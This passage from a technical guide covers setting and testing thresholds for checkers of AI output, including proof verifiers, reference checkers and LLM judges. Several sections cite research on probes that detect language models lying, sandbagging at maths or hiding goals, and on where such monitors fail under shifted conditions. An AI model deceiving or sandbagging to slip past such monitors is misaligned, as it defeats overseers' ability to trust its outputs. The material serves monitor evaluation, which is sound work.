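| Threshold | Positives confirmed | Negatives confirmed | Net benefit, perfect reviewers | Net benefit, real reviewers |
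|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 36 | 2 | 39 | 33 |
| Middle | 63 | 20 | 60 | 33 |
| Lenient | 81 | 100 | 40 | −69 |

(Net benefit is in catches per 100,000 cases.)

The middle threshold is clearly the best if reviewers are perfect, but with these reviewers it is no better than the strict one, and the lenient threshold is worse than having no checker. The line for flagging everything needs the same correction for reviewer error, since reviewers who read all 100,000 cases would wrongly confirm about 2,000.

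Reviewers may also get worse as the queue gets longer. If they recognised 90% of the positives sent to them at the strict threshold, 80% at the middle one and 60% at the lenient one, they would confirm 36, 56 and 54 positives. Recall after review would fall from the middle threshold to the lenient one, even though the checker's recall rises from 70% to 90%.

In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) raise this concern about software agents that keep asking their users for permission, citing older research on alarm fatigue. Their guard model decides whether an agent's next action should go ahead, go to the user or be refused. They plot the share of ask-worthy actions that the guard lets through against the share of harmless actions that it asks about. Both axes are rates, so the plot doesn't show how many questions a user gets. About a third of their test actions called for a question.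 If only one in 100 did, and the guard asked about 5% of the harmless actions, more than four out of five of its questions would be about harmless actions.

An operator can measure how often reviewers err at the workload each threshold would create by slipping cases with known answers into their queue. The plot of recall against workload can then show two lines, one for the positives the checker flags and one for those the reviewers confirm.

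## Testing the threshold on cases that did not choose it

An operator who picks the best point on any of these plots and reports its recall is using the same cases to choose the threshold and to test it. The reported recall will usually be too high, because the best threshold in a sweep partly reflects chance features of those cases that new cases won't share.

### Why the best point looks better than it is

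The problem is easy to see with a checker that guesses, because its true performance is known. Suppose it puts two positives and two negatives in random order, so that the six possible orders are equally likely. The true value of Youden's index (recall minus the false positive rate) is 0 at every threshold, but the sweep picks the threshold where the measured index is highest.

| Order, highest score first | Highest index in the sweep |
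|---|---|
| P P N N | 1 |
| P N P N | 0.5 |
| P N N P | 0.5 |
| N P P N | 0.5 |
| N P N P | 0 |
| N N P P | 0 |

The average is 0.42. If the choice to flag the top two cases had been made in advance, the average would be 0, because the bad orders would cancel the good ones. The sweep's result never falls below 0, because flagging nothing is always one of the options. The guessing checker's average falls to 0.12 with 50 cases of each class, and to 0.04 with 500 of each.

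The same thing happens with a useful checker. Leaving ties aside, the best threshold in a sweep is always at the score of a positive, and the next case down is always a negative. If the lowest flagged case were a negative, raising the threshold past it would remove a false alarm without missing another positive. If the next case down were a positive, lowering the threshold to include it would catch it without adding a false alarm. In the ten-case example, the index is highest at 0.70, the score of a positive, and the next case down is a negative at 0.60. Among new cases, a similar positive could easily score 0.68 and be missed.

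To meet a cap on the false positive rate, the operator lowers the threshold until one more false alarm in the sample would break the cap. The threshold is then as low as that sample of negatives happens to allow, so the false positive rate on new negatives will often be above the cap.

### How large the error is in medical tests

Leeflang, Moons and colleagues (2008), in *Bias in sensitivity and specificity caused by data-driven selection*, simulated studies of a medical test whose true sensitivity and specificity were both 84%. When each study chose its cut-off by Youden's index and evaluated the test on the same patients, the estimates were about 90% with 40 patients and 86% with 200. The shape of the score distributions had little effect on the size of the bias.

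Data from real patients show a similar pattern. In *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool*, Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) pooled 100 studies of a depression questionnaire, with 44,503 participants, and treated them as a whole population, in which the best cut-off by Youden's index was a score of 8 or higher. They then drew 1,000 random samples at each of four sizes, found each sample's best cut-off, and compared the sample's accuracy at that cut-off with the population's accuracy at 8.

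| Participants in the sample | People with depression, on average | Sensitivity overstated by |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 6.4 points |
| 200 | 20 | 4.9 points |
| 500 | 51 | 2.2 points |
| 1,000 | 102 | 1.8 points |

Specificity stayed within one point of its true value at every sample size, probably because only about 10% of the participants had depression. In a sample of 100, moving the cut-off past one depressed person changes sensitivity by ten points, while moving it past one healthy person changes specificity by about one. The cut-off chosen by the sweep therefore depends mainly on chance variation in the smaller class. Test sets for checkers of AI output usually contain few positives too, so recall (sensitivity) is likely to be the least reliable figure.

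The chosen cut-off is also unstable. Levis and colleagues cite earlier work on a questionnaire for postnatal depression, in which the chosen cut-off ranged from 5 to 17 across samples of 100 people and from 8 to 13 across samples of 1,000. They also cite a review of 172 depression-screening studies, which had a median of 194 participants and about 20 cases of depression. Three-quarters of those studies found a best cut-off that differed from the standard one, and in 40% of that group the researchers recommended using the new one. Many of the new cut-offs may be due to chance.

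The bias can also be too small to notice. *Evaluating cutpoints for the MHI-5 and MCS using the GHQ-12* set cut-offs for two mental health questionnaires on three-quarters of the data and tested them on the remaining quarter. Sensitivity and specificity were as likely to rise as to fall. Almost all the cut-offs were identical to those from the full data, which suggests that the sample was large enough to determine them reliably. An evaluator can easily run the same check. If the best threshold changes a lot when a quarter of the cases are left out, its measured performance is probably inflated.

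Leeflang and colleagues also tried three ways to reduce the bias without setting cases aside. One assumes that scores follow a particular distribution, another smooths the ROC curve, and the third, leave-one-out, chooses the cut-off on all patients but one, tests it on that patient, and repeats this for every patient. All three helped, but they performed worse when their assumptions were wrong. This is a concern when the score is a share of reject votes, because many scores equal the maximum and no bell curve fits them.

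Arredondo Montero (2025), in *A tailored fit that doesn't fit all*, found that diagnostic studies still often choose a threshold and evaluate it on the same data. Reviewers who grade these studies with QUADAS-2, a standard form for judging the risk of bias, often give them a good grade because they assume that a reported threshold was fixed in advance.

### A proof verifier tested both ways

The experiments with the proof verifier OSVERIFY include both kinds of test. Nie and colleagues compared it with plain voting on Putnam100, which has 58 invalid proofs (the positives) and 50 valid ones.

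Both scores are counts out of 16 votes. Voting counts the "reject" verdicts on the whole proof. For OSVERIFY, the model splits the proof into two parts and splits each part again, then looks for errors in the whole proof and in every part. The proof's OSVERIFY score is the highest number of "substantial" votes any one error received.

In the main results, Nie and colleagues swept the threshold over the test proofs and reported the highest recall that any threshold reached while rejecting at most 5% of the valid proofs, or two out of 50. In an appendix, they instead set the threshold on 100 other valid proofs, from problems outside Putnam100, and applied it to the test proofs.

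| | Voting: invalid proofs caught | Voting: valid proofs rejected | OSVERIFY: invalid proofs caught | OSVERIFY: valid proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold from the test proofs, 5% cap | 38.4% | at most 2 of 50 | 70.4% | at most 2 of 50 |
| Threshold from separate proofs, 5% cap | 0 of 58 | 0 of 50 | 45 of 58 (77.6%) | 2 of 50 |
| Threshold from separate proofs, 10% cap | 17 of 58 (29.3%) | 1 of 50 | 47 of 58 (81.0%) | 3 of 50 |

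With a 5% cap, voting went from catching more than a third of the invalid proofs to catching none. Judging how much of that drop comes from optimism in the first row requires knowing how the separate proofs were used to set the threshold.

#### The order-statistic rule

Nie and colleagues wanted to be 90% confident that the verifier would reject no more than 5% of valid proofs in general, not just 5% of those they had tried. They sorted the scores of the 100 valid proofs from lowest to highest, took the $k$th score as the threshold, and rejected only proofs that scored strictly above it. (This differs slightly from the usual convention of flagging cases at or above the threshold.)

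To find the right $k$, let $q$ be the score that exactly 5% of all valid proofs exceed. The true false positive rate is above 5% only if the threshold is below $q$. Since the threshold is the $k$th lowest of the 100 scores, this requires at least $k$ of them to be below $q$. Each score has a 95% chance of being below $q$, so the chance of breaking the cap is

$$\Pr\big(\text{Binomial}(100,\,0.95) \ge k\big)$$

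and the rule takes the smallest $k$ that keeps this chance at or below 10%.

| $k$ | Valid proofs allowed above the threshold | Chance that the true false positive rate is over 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0.6% |
| 99 | 1 | 3.7% |
| 98 | 2 | 11.8% |
| 97 | 3 | 25.8% |
| 95 | 5 | 61.6% |

So $k$ is 99. The bottom row shows the obvious rule for a 5% cap, which sets the threshold so that 5 of the 100 proofs score above it. This rule breaks the cap more than half the time. These chances assume no tied scores. Ties can only make the rule safer, because a proof that ties with the threshold passes.

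The derivation doesn't depend on the shape of the score distribution or on how good the verifier is. A bad verifier gives valid proofs the same protection but catches few invalid ones.

#### How many negatives the rule needs

The strictest possible choice is to put the threshold at the highest score among the $n$ negatives and flag only cases above it. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, even this breaks a cap of $\tau$ with probability $(1-\tau)^n$. Keeping that chance at or below 10% requires

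$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.1}{\ln(1-\tau)} \approx \frac{2.3}{\tau}$$

| Cap on the false positive rate | Fewest negatives for 90% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5% | 45 |
| 1% | 230 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 |

An evaluator with 100 valid proofs can't use this method to set a threshold for a 1% cap, however good the verifier is.

Collecting more than the minimum of 45 negatives also helps, because with only 45, the highest-scoring one alone determines the threshold. With more negatives, a larger share of them can score above the threshold, which allows a lower threshold and raises recall.

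| Negatives in the threshold-setting data | Allowed above the threshold, 5% cap | As a share |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0 | 0% |
| 100 | 1 | 1% |
| 200 | 5 | 2.5% |
| 1,000 | 40 | 4.0% |
| 10,000 | 471 | 4.7% |

With 100 negatives, a nominal 5% cap on the false positive rate works like a 1% cap. Labelling 1,000 negatives recovers most of the difference, and labelling more than that adds little.

#### Why voting fell to zero

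For voting, the 99th score was 16, the highest possible, so the verifier passed every proof. At least two of the 100 valid proofs must have received 16 reject votes. For OSVERIFY, the 99th score was 15, so at most one valid proof scored 16, and the verifier could reject proofs with that score.

The third row of the results helps separate the causes of the fall. For a 10% cap the rule gives $k = 95$, the same value the obvious rule gives for a 5% cap. Voting would therefore have caught 29.3% of the invalid proofs if someone had used the separate proofs but allowed 5 of the 100 to score above the threshold. Moving to separate proofs accounts for about nine points of the fall, or five proofs out of 58, which could be chance. The other 29 points come from requiring 90% confidence with a score that has only 17 values.

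Voting may therefore still be useful despite the zero. Rejecting a proof only when all 16 judgments are negative needs no sweep, and in the main experiments this rule caught 19.7% of the invalid proofs within the 5% limit. The 100 separate proofs were too few to confirm that the rule was safe. If its true false positive rate is 2%, it had about a 40% chance of passing with 100 valid proofs and would have a 79% chance with 200. A laboratory that likes the rule's low cost could reasonably label another 100 proofs before giving up on it.

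The rise in OSVERIFY's recall from 70.4% to 77.6% isn't evidence that a separate threshold improves a verifier, because the first figure is an average over 2,000 redraws of the model's judgments, with a standard deviation of 14 points, and the second comes from a single set of votes. The redraws also don't remove the optimistic bias of testing a threshold on the cases used to choose it, since a new threshold is chosen on the same 108 proofs each time.

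The figures from test-chosen thresholds are even less stable when no valid proof may be rejected, because the single highest-scoring valid proof then sets the threshold. With gpt-5-mini as the model, OSVERIFY's recall under that limit on the research-level benchmark was 33.9%, with a standard deviation of 25.5 points.

#### Other settings that the test proofs chose

Evaluators can tune more than the threshold. To compare methods at the same budget, Nie and colleagues varied the number of votes on each proposed error from 1 to 16 and the number of rounds of splitting from 0 to 4. This gave up to 80 settings, each with its own threshold sweep. For each budget, they reported the best result on the test proofs.

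At about 128,000 tokens per proof and a 5% cap, OSVERIFY's best setting caught 86.2% of the invalid proofs in Putnam100, compared with 70.4% in the main results. Some of the gain may be real, since deeper splitting finds more errors, but some is probably luck, because this is the best of many settings tested on 58 invalid and 50 valid proofs. Voting, which had only the number of judgments to vary, reached 41.4%. A method with more settings has more chances to be lucky, so comparing best results slightly favours OSVERIFY, but the 45-point difference is far too large to be explained that way.

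#### Which valid proofs the cap covers

The rule's guarantee applies to proofs drawn from the same source as the 100 in the data used to set the threshold. The valid proofs in Putnam100 are official solutions, written by people and polished for publication, while the invalid ones were written by language models. When an expert uses the verifier to look for new results, most of the valid proofs it checks would be written by models. The experiment doesn't show whether these would receive more or fewer reject votes than official solutions.

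The 100 proofs also came from the pool that Nie and colleagues used to train an improved version of OSVERIFY. This experiment used the untrained version, so the proofs were new to it. The trained version had learned from proposed errors in that pool, and would probably give these valid proofs lower scores than unfamiliar valid proofs. A threshold set on these 100 proofs would then be too low. The data used to set a threshold has to be separate from the training data as well as from the test data.

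### A threshold set on the wrong unit

A threshold can be wrong even when it is set on separate data. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) reported that a probe trained on a language model's activations caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false positive rate of 1%. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they found that the released code set the threshold using individual tokens pooled across samples, although the detector classified whole samples. With the threshold corrected, recall fell to 73.2%.

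The error was in the threshold, not in the scores or the ROC curve. A lower recall from the same scores means a higher threshold, so the original threshold must have been too low, and more than 1% of the harmless samples must have scored above it. The 96% recall is on the curve, but at a false positive rate higher than the reported 1%.

Pooling tokens can make a threshold too high or too low. If a sample's score is the average over its tokens, a threshold that 1% of tokens exceed would tend to be too high, because averages usually vary less than single tokens. But a pool of tokens gives long samples more weight, which can make the threshold too low. Suppose there are 980 harmless responses of 200 tokens each, with ordinary scores, and 20 harmless responses of five tokens each, with high scores throughout. The short responses contribute only 100 of the 196,100 tokens, so a threshold that 1%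 of all tokens exceed would sit among the ordinary scores, and all 20 short responses would be above it. The false positive rate per response would be at least 2%, twice the target.

Pooling is far worse if each response is instead scored by its highest token score. If tokens were independent, a threshold that 1% of tokens exceed would flag 87% of harmless 200-token responses.

One way to catch mistakes of this kind is to apply the frozen threshold to new negatives, count how many whole cases the checker flags, and compare that count with the target. At a true false-positive rate of 1%, the checker should flag about 10 of 1,000 harmless responses. A count of 30 would mean that something in the threshold code or the data is wrong. Recall alone would not reveal the problem, because a threshold that is too low raises recall.

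### Choosing among many thresholds with a guarantee

The order-statistic rule works because lowering the threshold can only raise the false positive rate. But lowering it can raise or reduce many other quantities an operator cares about, such as the share of mistakes among the cases a checker decides alone. One could test several thresholds on labelled data and keep one that meets the target, but each test might pass a bad threshold. With 20 independent tests, each with a 10% chance of that mistake, the chance of at least one such mistake is 88%.

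*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of threshold as a multiple testing problem. For each candidate threshold, the evaluator assumes that the true error rate is above the target and calculates the probability, called a p-value, of a result at least as good as the one observed. If the p-value is small enough, the evaluator clears the threshold for use. A correction for the number of tests keeps the chance of clearing *any* bad threshold at or below a chosen limit, such as 10%.

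The simplest correction divides the 10% limit by the number of thresholds, so 20 thresholds would each need a p-value of 0.5% or less. Fixed-sequence testing is often better. The evaluator lists the thresholds in advance, starting with the one most likely to be safe, and tests them in that order, each at the full 10%. Testing stops at the first failure, and the operator may use any threshold that passed.

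No division is needed, because the evaluator can't clear any bad threshold without clearing the first one in the list whose true error rate is above the target. The chance of clearing that one is at most 10%, and the thresholds after it don't add to the risk.

The rule that Nie and colleagues used is a special case. Testing starts at the highest threshold, checks whether the false positive rate is below 5%, and moves down until a test fails. With 100 valid proofs, a test passes if at most one of them scores above the threshold, so testing stops at the same threshold as the order-statistic rule.

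#### Trust or Escalate

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) used fixed-sequence testing in *Trust or Escalate* to decide when a language model may act as a judge. The judge picks the better of two answers to a question. If its confidence is below a threshold, it abstains, and the comparison goes to a stronger, more expensive model. The operator sets a target, such as agreeing with human preferences on at least 80% of the comparisons the system decides, and the procedure looks for thresholds that meet it.

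They measure confidence by showing the judge example preferences from different human annotators, asking it to answer as each would, and taking the share of these simulated annotators who agree.

Suppose there are 500 comparisons with human labels, a target of 80% agreement and a 10% limit on the chance of being wrong. The p-value is the chance of seeing so few disagreements if the true disagreement rate were 20%.

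| Lowest confidence accepted | Comparisons decided | Disagreements with humans | Agreement | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 5 | 92% | 1.2% | pass |
| 0.90 | 150 | 18 | 88% | 0.7% | pass |
| 0.80 | 260 | 42 | 84% | 6.8% | pass |
| 0.70 | 350 | 63 | 82% | 19% | fail, stop |
| 0.60 | 450 | 78 | 83% | 8.6% | not tested |

The operator would set the threshold at 0.80, and the judge would decide 52% of the comparisons. Agreement at 0.70 was also above 80%, but not by enough to rule out chance. The last row would have passed if tested alone, but using it would break the guarantee, because that would mean picking from the list after seeing the results. Dividing the 10% among the five thresholds would require a p-value of at most 2% for each, so the operator would have to stop at 0.90 and escalate 70% of the comparisons.

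Jung and colleagues tested their method on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on the better of two chatbot answers. On one subset, GPT-4 almost never reached 80% agreement with the human votes when it judged every comparison. Their cascade, which included models as small as Mistral-7B, decided almost 80% of the comparisons and kept agreement above 80% on those. An operator would still need people to judge the rest, which are likely to be the hardest.

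In a cascade, each model needs its own threshold, tested on the cases that would reach it. If every model agrees with humans on at least 80% of the cases it decides, so does the whole cascade. But if each of three models is tested with a 10% chance of passing a bad threshold, the chance that at least one bad threshold passes could be as high as 30%. An evaluator who wants 10% overall should test each model at about 3.3%.

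#### What the guarantee assumes

The calculation treats the labelled cases as independent random draws from the cases the checker will be used on. Five hundred comparisons from 20 users would give less certainty than the p-values suggest. A guarantee from last year's questions may not hold for this year's, which needs separate checks. The evaluator must also fix the list of thresholds and their order before anyone sees the results on the labelled data, but can use other data to find a good order.

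The guarantee is also relative to the labels, whether or not they are correct. In *Trust or Escalate*, it covers agreement with human votes, so if people prefer a confident wrong answer, a judge that shares their preference can still meet the target.

The target applies to agreement averaged over all cases. At the threshold of 0.80 in the invented example, the judge might disagree with humans on 16 of 200 everyday questions and 26 of 60 mathematics questions. The threshold passes because overall agreement is about 84%, with 42 disagreements in 260, even though the judge is barely better than a coin flip on mathematics. An operator who needs 80% agreement on each subject has to run the procedure separately for each, with enough labelled cases in each.

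Finally, the operator runs the 10% risk once, when drawing the labelled data. If the draw was unlucky, the threshold stays bad for as long as it is in use, which is a reason to test it on further cases even when it comes with a guarantee.

### The order of work

1. Split the labelled cases into threshold-setting data and test data before running any sweep. Everything that shares a problem, a user or a source document should go to the same side. Cooney and colleagues separated two things at once in their main test of prompted lying. They tuned their detectors on 3,000 samples and evaluated them on about 5,000 others, with different trivia questions and different instructions to lie or be truthful. A detector that had merely learned to recognise particular instructions would gain nothing from that on the evaluation set.

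2. Decide how many cases of each class go where. A cap on the false positive rate needs only negatives, so all the scarce positives can be kept for the test. With 400 valid proofs and 60 invalid ones, for example, 200 valid proofs could set the threshold, leaving 200 valid and all 60 invalid for testing. If the requirement is a minimum recall, the roles are reversed. Guaranteeing 80% recall with 90% confidence takes at least 11 positives, and guaranteeing 95% takes at least 45.

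3. Freeze the checker. This includes the model version, the prompt, the number of votes, the rule for combining scores and the treatment of abstentions. "Reject at 16 votes" means nothing for a verifier that now collects 32. Less obvious changes matter too. OSVERIFY takes the highest score over all the errors it proposes, so splitting proofs more finely gives every valid proof more chances of a high score, and the old threshold would reject too many. Anyone who wants to compare prompts or settings should do it on a third set of cases, or at least on the threshold-setting data, with a correction for the number of options.

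4. Choose the threshold with a rule written down in advance, and record the number itself. If no threshold meets the cap, as with voting at 5%, the choices are to label more cases, to find a score with more distinct values, or to accept a higher cap. Accepting a higher cap is a decision about how many valid proofs the operator is willing to lose, and should be made as one.

5. Run the test once. Both rates at the frozen threshold then get exact binomial intervals, which are valid because the test cases had no part in the choice. If the result is disappointing, the evaluator can go back and change the threshold, but the test data has then become threshold-setting data and the next test needs new cases. Dropping a few odd test cases after seeing which ones failed has the same effect.

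6. Report the result at the frozen threshold, together with the best point that a sweep of the test data would have given under the same cap. The first figure is what an operator can expect. The second shows what the scores might allow with a better-placed threshold. For voting on Putnam100 the two are 0% and 38.4%, and a gap that wide is a reason to collect more threshold-setting data before rejecting the method.

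## Checking that the threshold still works when conditions change

Test results at a frozen threshold describe one mixture of cases, scored by one version of the checker. In use, positives may become more or less common, new kinds of cases may appear, or the checker may start to score the same cases differently.

| Change | ROC curve | Recall and false positive rate at the old threshold | Precision |
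|---|---|---|---|
| More or fewer positives of the same kind | stays | stay | moves |
| New kinds of case | usually moves | usually move | usually moves |
| New model version, prompt or input format | stays if the scores only shift, otherwise moves | move | usually moves |

An operator may notice nothing except a longer or shorter review queue, whichever of these has happened. The remedies are different, though.

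### A new base rate

When positives become more common but remain the same kind of positives, only precision and workload change. Kim and colleagues calculated that Claude Opus 4.7 would have a precision of 2.9% if 0.5% of references were fabricated, and 71.6% if 30% were.

If the base rate changes, a threshold set by a cap on the false positive rate can stay where it is, but one chosen to minimize a weighted total of misses and false alarms may have to move. In the 100,000-case example, where a miss counts as much as 100 false alarms, the middle threshold had the lowest total at a base rate of 0.1%. If positives became ten times as common, the lenient threshold's total would be 14,950, less than half the middle threshold's 30,990.

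The team can't tell from the number of flags alone whether the base rate has changed. At the middle threshold, it normally gets 1,069 flags a day, of which 70 are correct. If the number rises to 2,000 while recall and the false positive rate are unchanged, the base rate must have risen to about 1.4%, and about half of the flags are correct. If the false positive rate has risen to 1.9% instead, fewer than 4% are correct. The team could distinguish these cases by reading 50 random flags, of which about 25 would be correct if the base rate had risen and about two if the false positive rate had.

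### New kinds of case

Language models that check references from memory have trouble with papers published after their training data ends. Kim and colleagues measured this by comparing results on 300 genuine references from 2024 and 2025 with results on the older papers in HALLMARK. They also tested biomedical papers from two periods. The table gives the false positive rates.

| | Machine learning, 2021–2023 | Machine learning, 2024–2025 | Biomedical, 2021–2023 | Biomedical, 2026 |
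|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 41.1% | 75.9% | 10.5% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.0% | 59.5% | 1.3% | 99.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 53.3% | 80.9% | 97.4% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 9.9% | 95.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.2% | 7.3% | 12.5% | 94.8% |

GPT-5.1's recall also rose, from 83.7% of the fabrications among the older papers to 95.8% among the newer ones, because the model tends to flag whatever it doesn't recognise. Someone who tracked only recall would have thought the checker was improving.

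Averaging 2024 and 2025 also obscures how much more often the models flagged genuine references from 2025. GPT-5.1, whose training data ends in September 2024, flagged 56% of the genuine references from 2024 and 99% of those from 2025. It also flagged every fabricated reference from 2025, so its verdicts for that year were useless for telling the two apart. GPT-5.4, whose training data ends eleven months later, flagged 57% of the same genuine references from 2025, but it still flagged 28% of those from 2024, which its training data should have covered.

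The two Claude models kept their rates on the 2024–2025 papers, possibly because they remember those papers, and memory wouldn't help with papers they have never seen. To test this explanation, Kim and colleagues gave each model the titles and years of 150 genuine recent papers and asked who wrote them. Opus 4.7 could name the authors for 29% of the papers, but it also accepted 84% of the rest, so memory explains little of its low rate. Sonnet 4.6 accepted only half of the papers it couldn't recall.

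Both models failed on biomedical papers from 2026, flagging about 95% of the genuine references. A model that passes on one new batch of cases can still fail on the next.

Most of the false alarms in the last column came from the new dates rather than the biomedical field. The models' outputs gave the date as the reason for 89% of them, often because the model treated 2026 as a future date. On biomedical papers from 2021 to 2023, eight of the eleven models Kim and colleagues tried had a lower false positive rate than on machine learning papers of the same age. The main exception was Qwen3-235B, which classified legitimate biology preprints as fabrications. Testing the new field and the new dates separately made it possible to distinguish their effects, which the last column alone would not have done.

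### From prompted lies to trained ones

A threshold can fail just as badly when the positives change. Researchers usually develop lie detectors on models instructed to lie, because such lies are easy to produce. Cooney and colleagues tested whether these detectors also work on models trained to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender or a habit of underperforming at mathematics.

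For three of their detectors, Cooney and colleagues used a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary, harmless text from a public set of answers to everyday instructions. They report the results as balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of negatives not flagged. A detector that guesses at random scores 0.5, as does one that flags everything or nothing.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
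|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that reads the answer itself | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Probe that reads the reply to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Classifier that uses 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

(The figures are medians over the models tested.)

A balanced accuracy of 0.52 means recall is only four percentage points above the false positive rate. If the detector still flagged 1% of honest answers, it would catch about 5% of lies, compared with about 71% at a balanced accuracy of 0.85.

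The two probes have the same AUROC on trained lies, but one performs much better at its threshold. If the scores of lies and honest answers followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.75 would allow a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 at the best threshold. The probe that reads the reply to "did you lie?" came close to that. The other probe fell well short, probably in large part because its threshold was in the wrong place. No threshold would make the classifier that uses unrelated questions perform well, since under the same assumption its AUROC of 0.62 allows a balanced accuracy of about 0.59 at best.

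Cooney and colleagues also prompted ordinary models to hide the user's gender, so that they told the same lie without being trained to. The "did you lie?" probe still had a balanced accuracy of 0.85 on these models, which suggests that the training caused its drop. The other two detectors were near chance even without the training, so the subject of the lie was enough to make them fail. Both would have seemed to work if tested only on the original set of prompted lies.

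### A good AUROC with a useless threshold

If every score shifts by the same amount, the AUROC doesn't change, just as it didn't when the ten-case checker's scores were halved. But a fixed threshold then falls at a different place among the scores.

Suppose the scores of negatives and positives each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the two means are 3 apart, and the operator sets the threshold for a false positive rate of 1%.

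| | AUROC | Recall | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original setting | 0.98 | 75% | 1% | 0.87 |
| All scores 1.5 lower | 0.98 | 20% | under 0.01% | 0.60 |
| All scores 1.5 higher | 0.98 | 98% | 20% | 0.89 |

Balanced accuracy reveals the downward shift but not the upward one. It rises slightly in the last row, although the false positive rate there is twenty times its target. Evaluators who test a fixed threshold in a new setting should therefore report both rates.

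In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tested whether thresholds for a new set of lie-detecting probes still worked on a different kind of lie from the one in the training data. They trained the probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Half of the transcripts contained a statement that contradicted something established earlier in the text. They then set each threshold at the score that 5% of 2,500 unused honest transcripts exceeded, and applied it to the new kind of lie.

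For this test they picked multiple-choice questions that a model had answered the same way ten times out of ten. They then told the model that the answer key marked a particular letter. After the model argued for that letter, they had it say in the next turn that it would have given the same answer without the key. This statement was a lie if the model hadn't believed in the letter it argued for, and honest if the key agreed with the model's own answer.

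On the larger models, the most complex of the four probe designs flagged 53% to 97% of the lies and 0% to 7% of the honest answers, so its 5% threshold still worked well. On the two smallest models, this probe and another that also reads many tokens flagged between 20% and 97% of the honest answers. The same procedure set the thresholds for every model, so success on a large model would have been a poor reason to skip testing a small one.

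Hollinsworth and colleagues found the opposite failure when they tested whether probes could detect false answers that models developed in China gave to politically sensitive questions. On Kimi K3, a very large open-weight model, all four probe designs had an AUROC of at least 0.98. At the 5% threshold, none of them raised a false alarm and two caught every false answer, but the simplest, a linear probe, caught only 17%.

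Part of that gap exists because the AUROC and the threshold used different scores. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked "Did you respond truthfully?" and filled in the reply themselves. For the AUROC, they used the probe's score with "Yes" filled in minus its score with "No", which cancels anything about the transcript that shifts both scores equally. The threshold used the "Yes" score alone. An AUROC shows how well a threshold could perform only if both use the same score.

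A default threshold can fail in the same way. In the same study, an activation oracle (a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations) scored lies from eight models with hidden goals. Its AUROC was between 0.80 and 1.00 on all eight, but on five the lies typically scored below 0.5. An operator who flagged scores above 0.5 would have missed most of those lies, even though they usually scored higher than the honest answers.

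### A changed checker

Changing the prompt can shift a language model's operating point as much as changing a threshold. Kim and colleagues gave four models the same 150 references with four versions of the instructions. The false positive rates were as follows.

| | Standard prompt | Without the list of error types | Encouraged to admit uncertainty | Shortened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.1% | 10.1% | 1.5% | 7.4% |
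| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.0% | 8.7% | 8.7% | 10.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 58.0% | 42.0% | 25.0% | 21.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 89.9% | 76.8% | 60.0% | 66.7% |

Three of the models moved by 10 to 37 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Flash by about four. The models' ranking barely changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.90 between prompts. An editor can therefore use a published comparison to help choose a model, but can't expect to get the same false positive rate with a different prompt.

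The lower false alarm rates also came with lower recall. Sonnet's recall fell from 91% with the standard prompt to 67% with the one that encouraged uncertainty. Its false alarm rate of 1.5% is also imprecise, because it reflects a single false alarm among only 69 genuine references. The true rate could be as high as 8%.

A prompt that improves one model's performance may do little for another, or make it much worse. Kim and colleagues reminded models that a paper might be newer than their training data. Sonnet 4.6 then declined to judge 49% of the recent references but only 9% of the older ones, which is roughly the desired behavior. GPT-5.1 declined to judge 94% of the recent references and 53% of the older ones.

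The checker can also change even when its operator changes nothing. Kim and colleagues ran two hosted models on the same references in May and September 2026, keeping the model names, prompt and settings the same. The last column assumes that 2% of references are fabricated.

| | Recall | False positive rate | F1 on the benchmark | Flags per 10,000 references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, May | 75.2% | 7.2% | 0.830 | 856 |
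| Claude Opus 4.7, September | 90.6% | 15.4% | 0.890 | 1,690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, May | 78.1% | 12.7% | 0.827 | 1,401 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, September | 91.6% | 16.1% | 0.893 | 1,761 |

Both models' F1 scores improved. A conference that used Opus would have caught about 31 more fabrications per 10,000 references, but its reviewers would have had nearly twice as many flags to check. Variation between runs is unlikely to explain a change of this size. When Kim and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 three times on the same 150 references, its false positive rate had a standard deviation of 0.9 points.

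Drift can also be mistaken for an effect of new cases. If Kim and colleagues had compared May results on recent papers with September results on older ones, the false positive rates would have seemed 4 and 8 points lower on recent papers. They avoided this by comparing recent and older papers within the same period.

The input format can also affect a probe's performance. Some chat software removes a model's earlier reasoning from the conversation and some keeps it. When Hollinsworth and colleagues kept the reasoning while monitoring agents for sabotage, the AUROC of every probe on the smallest Nemotron-3 model fell by 0.13 to 0.17, leaving them all between 0.47 and 0.60. The largest Nemotron-3 model was almost unaffected.

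A checker that looks up papers in external databases also depends on those databases staying available. Two of the databases that the HALLMARK agents used put restrictions on free access. If a checker treats a failed lookup as "no such paper", it will wrongly flag real papers as nonexistent during an outage.

### Checks to run before and during use

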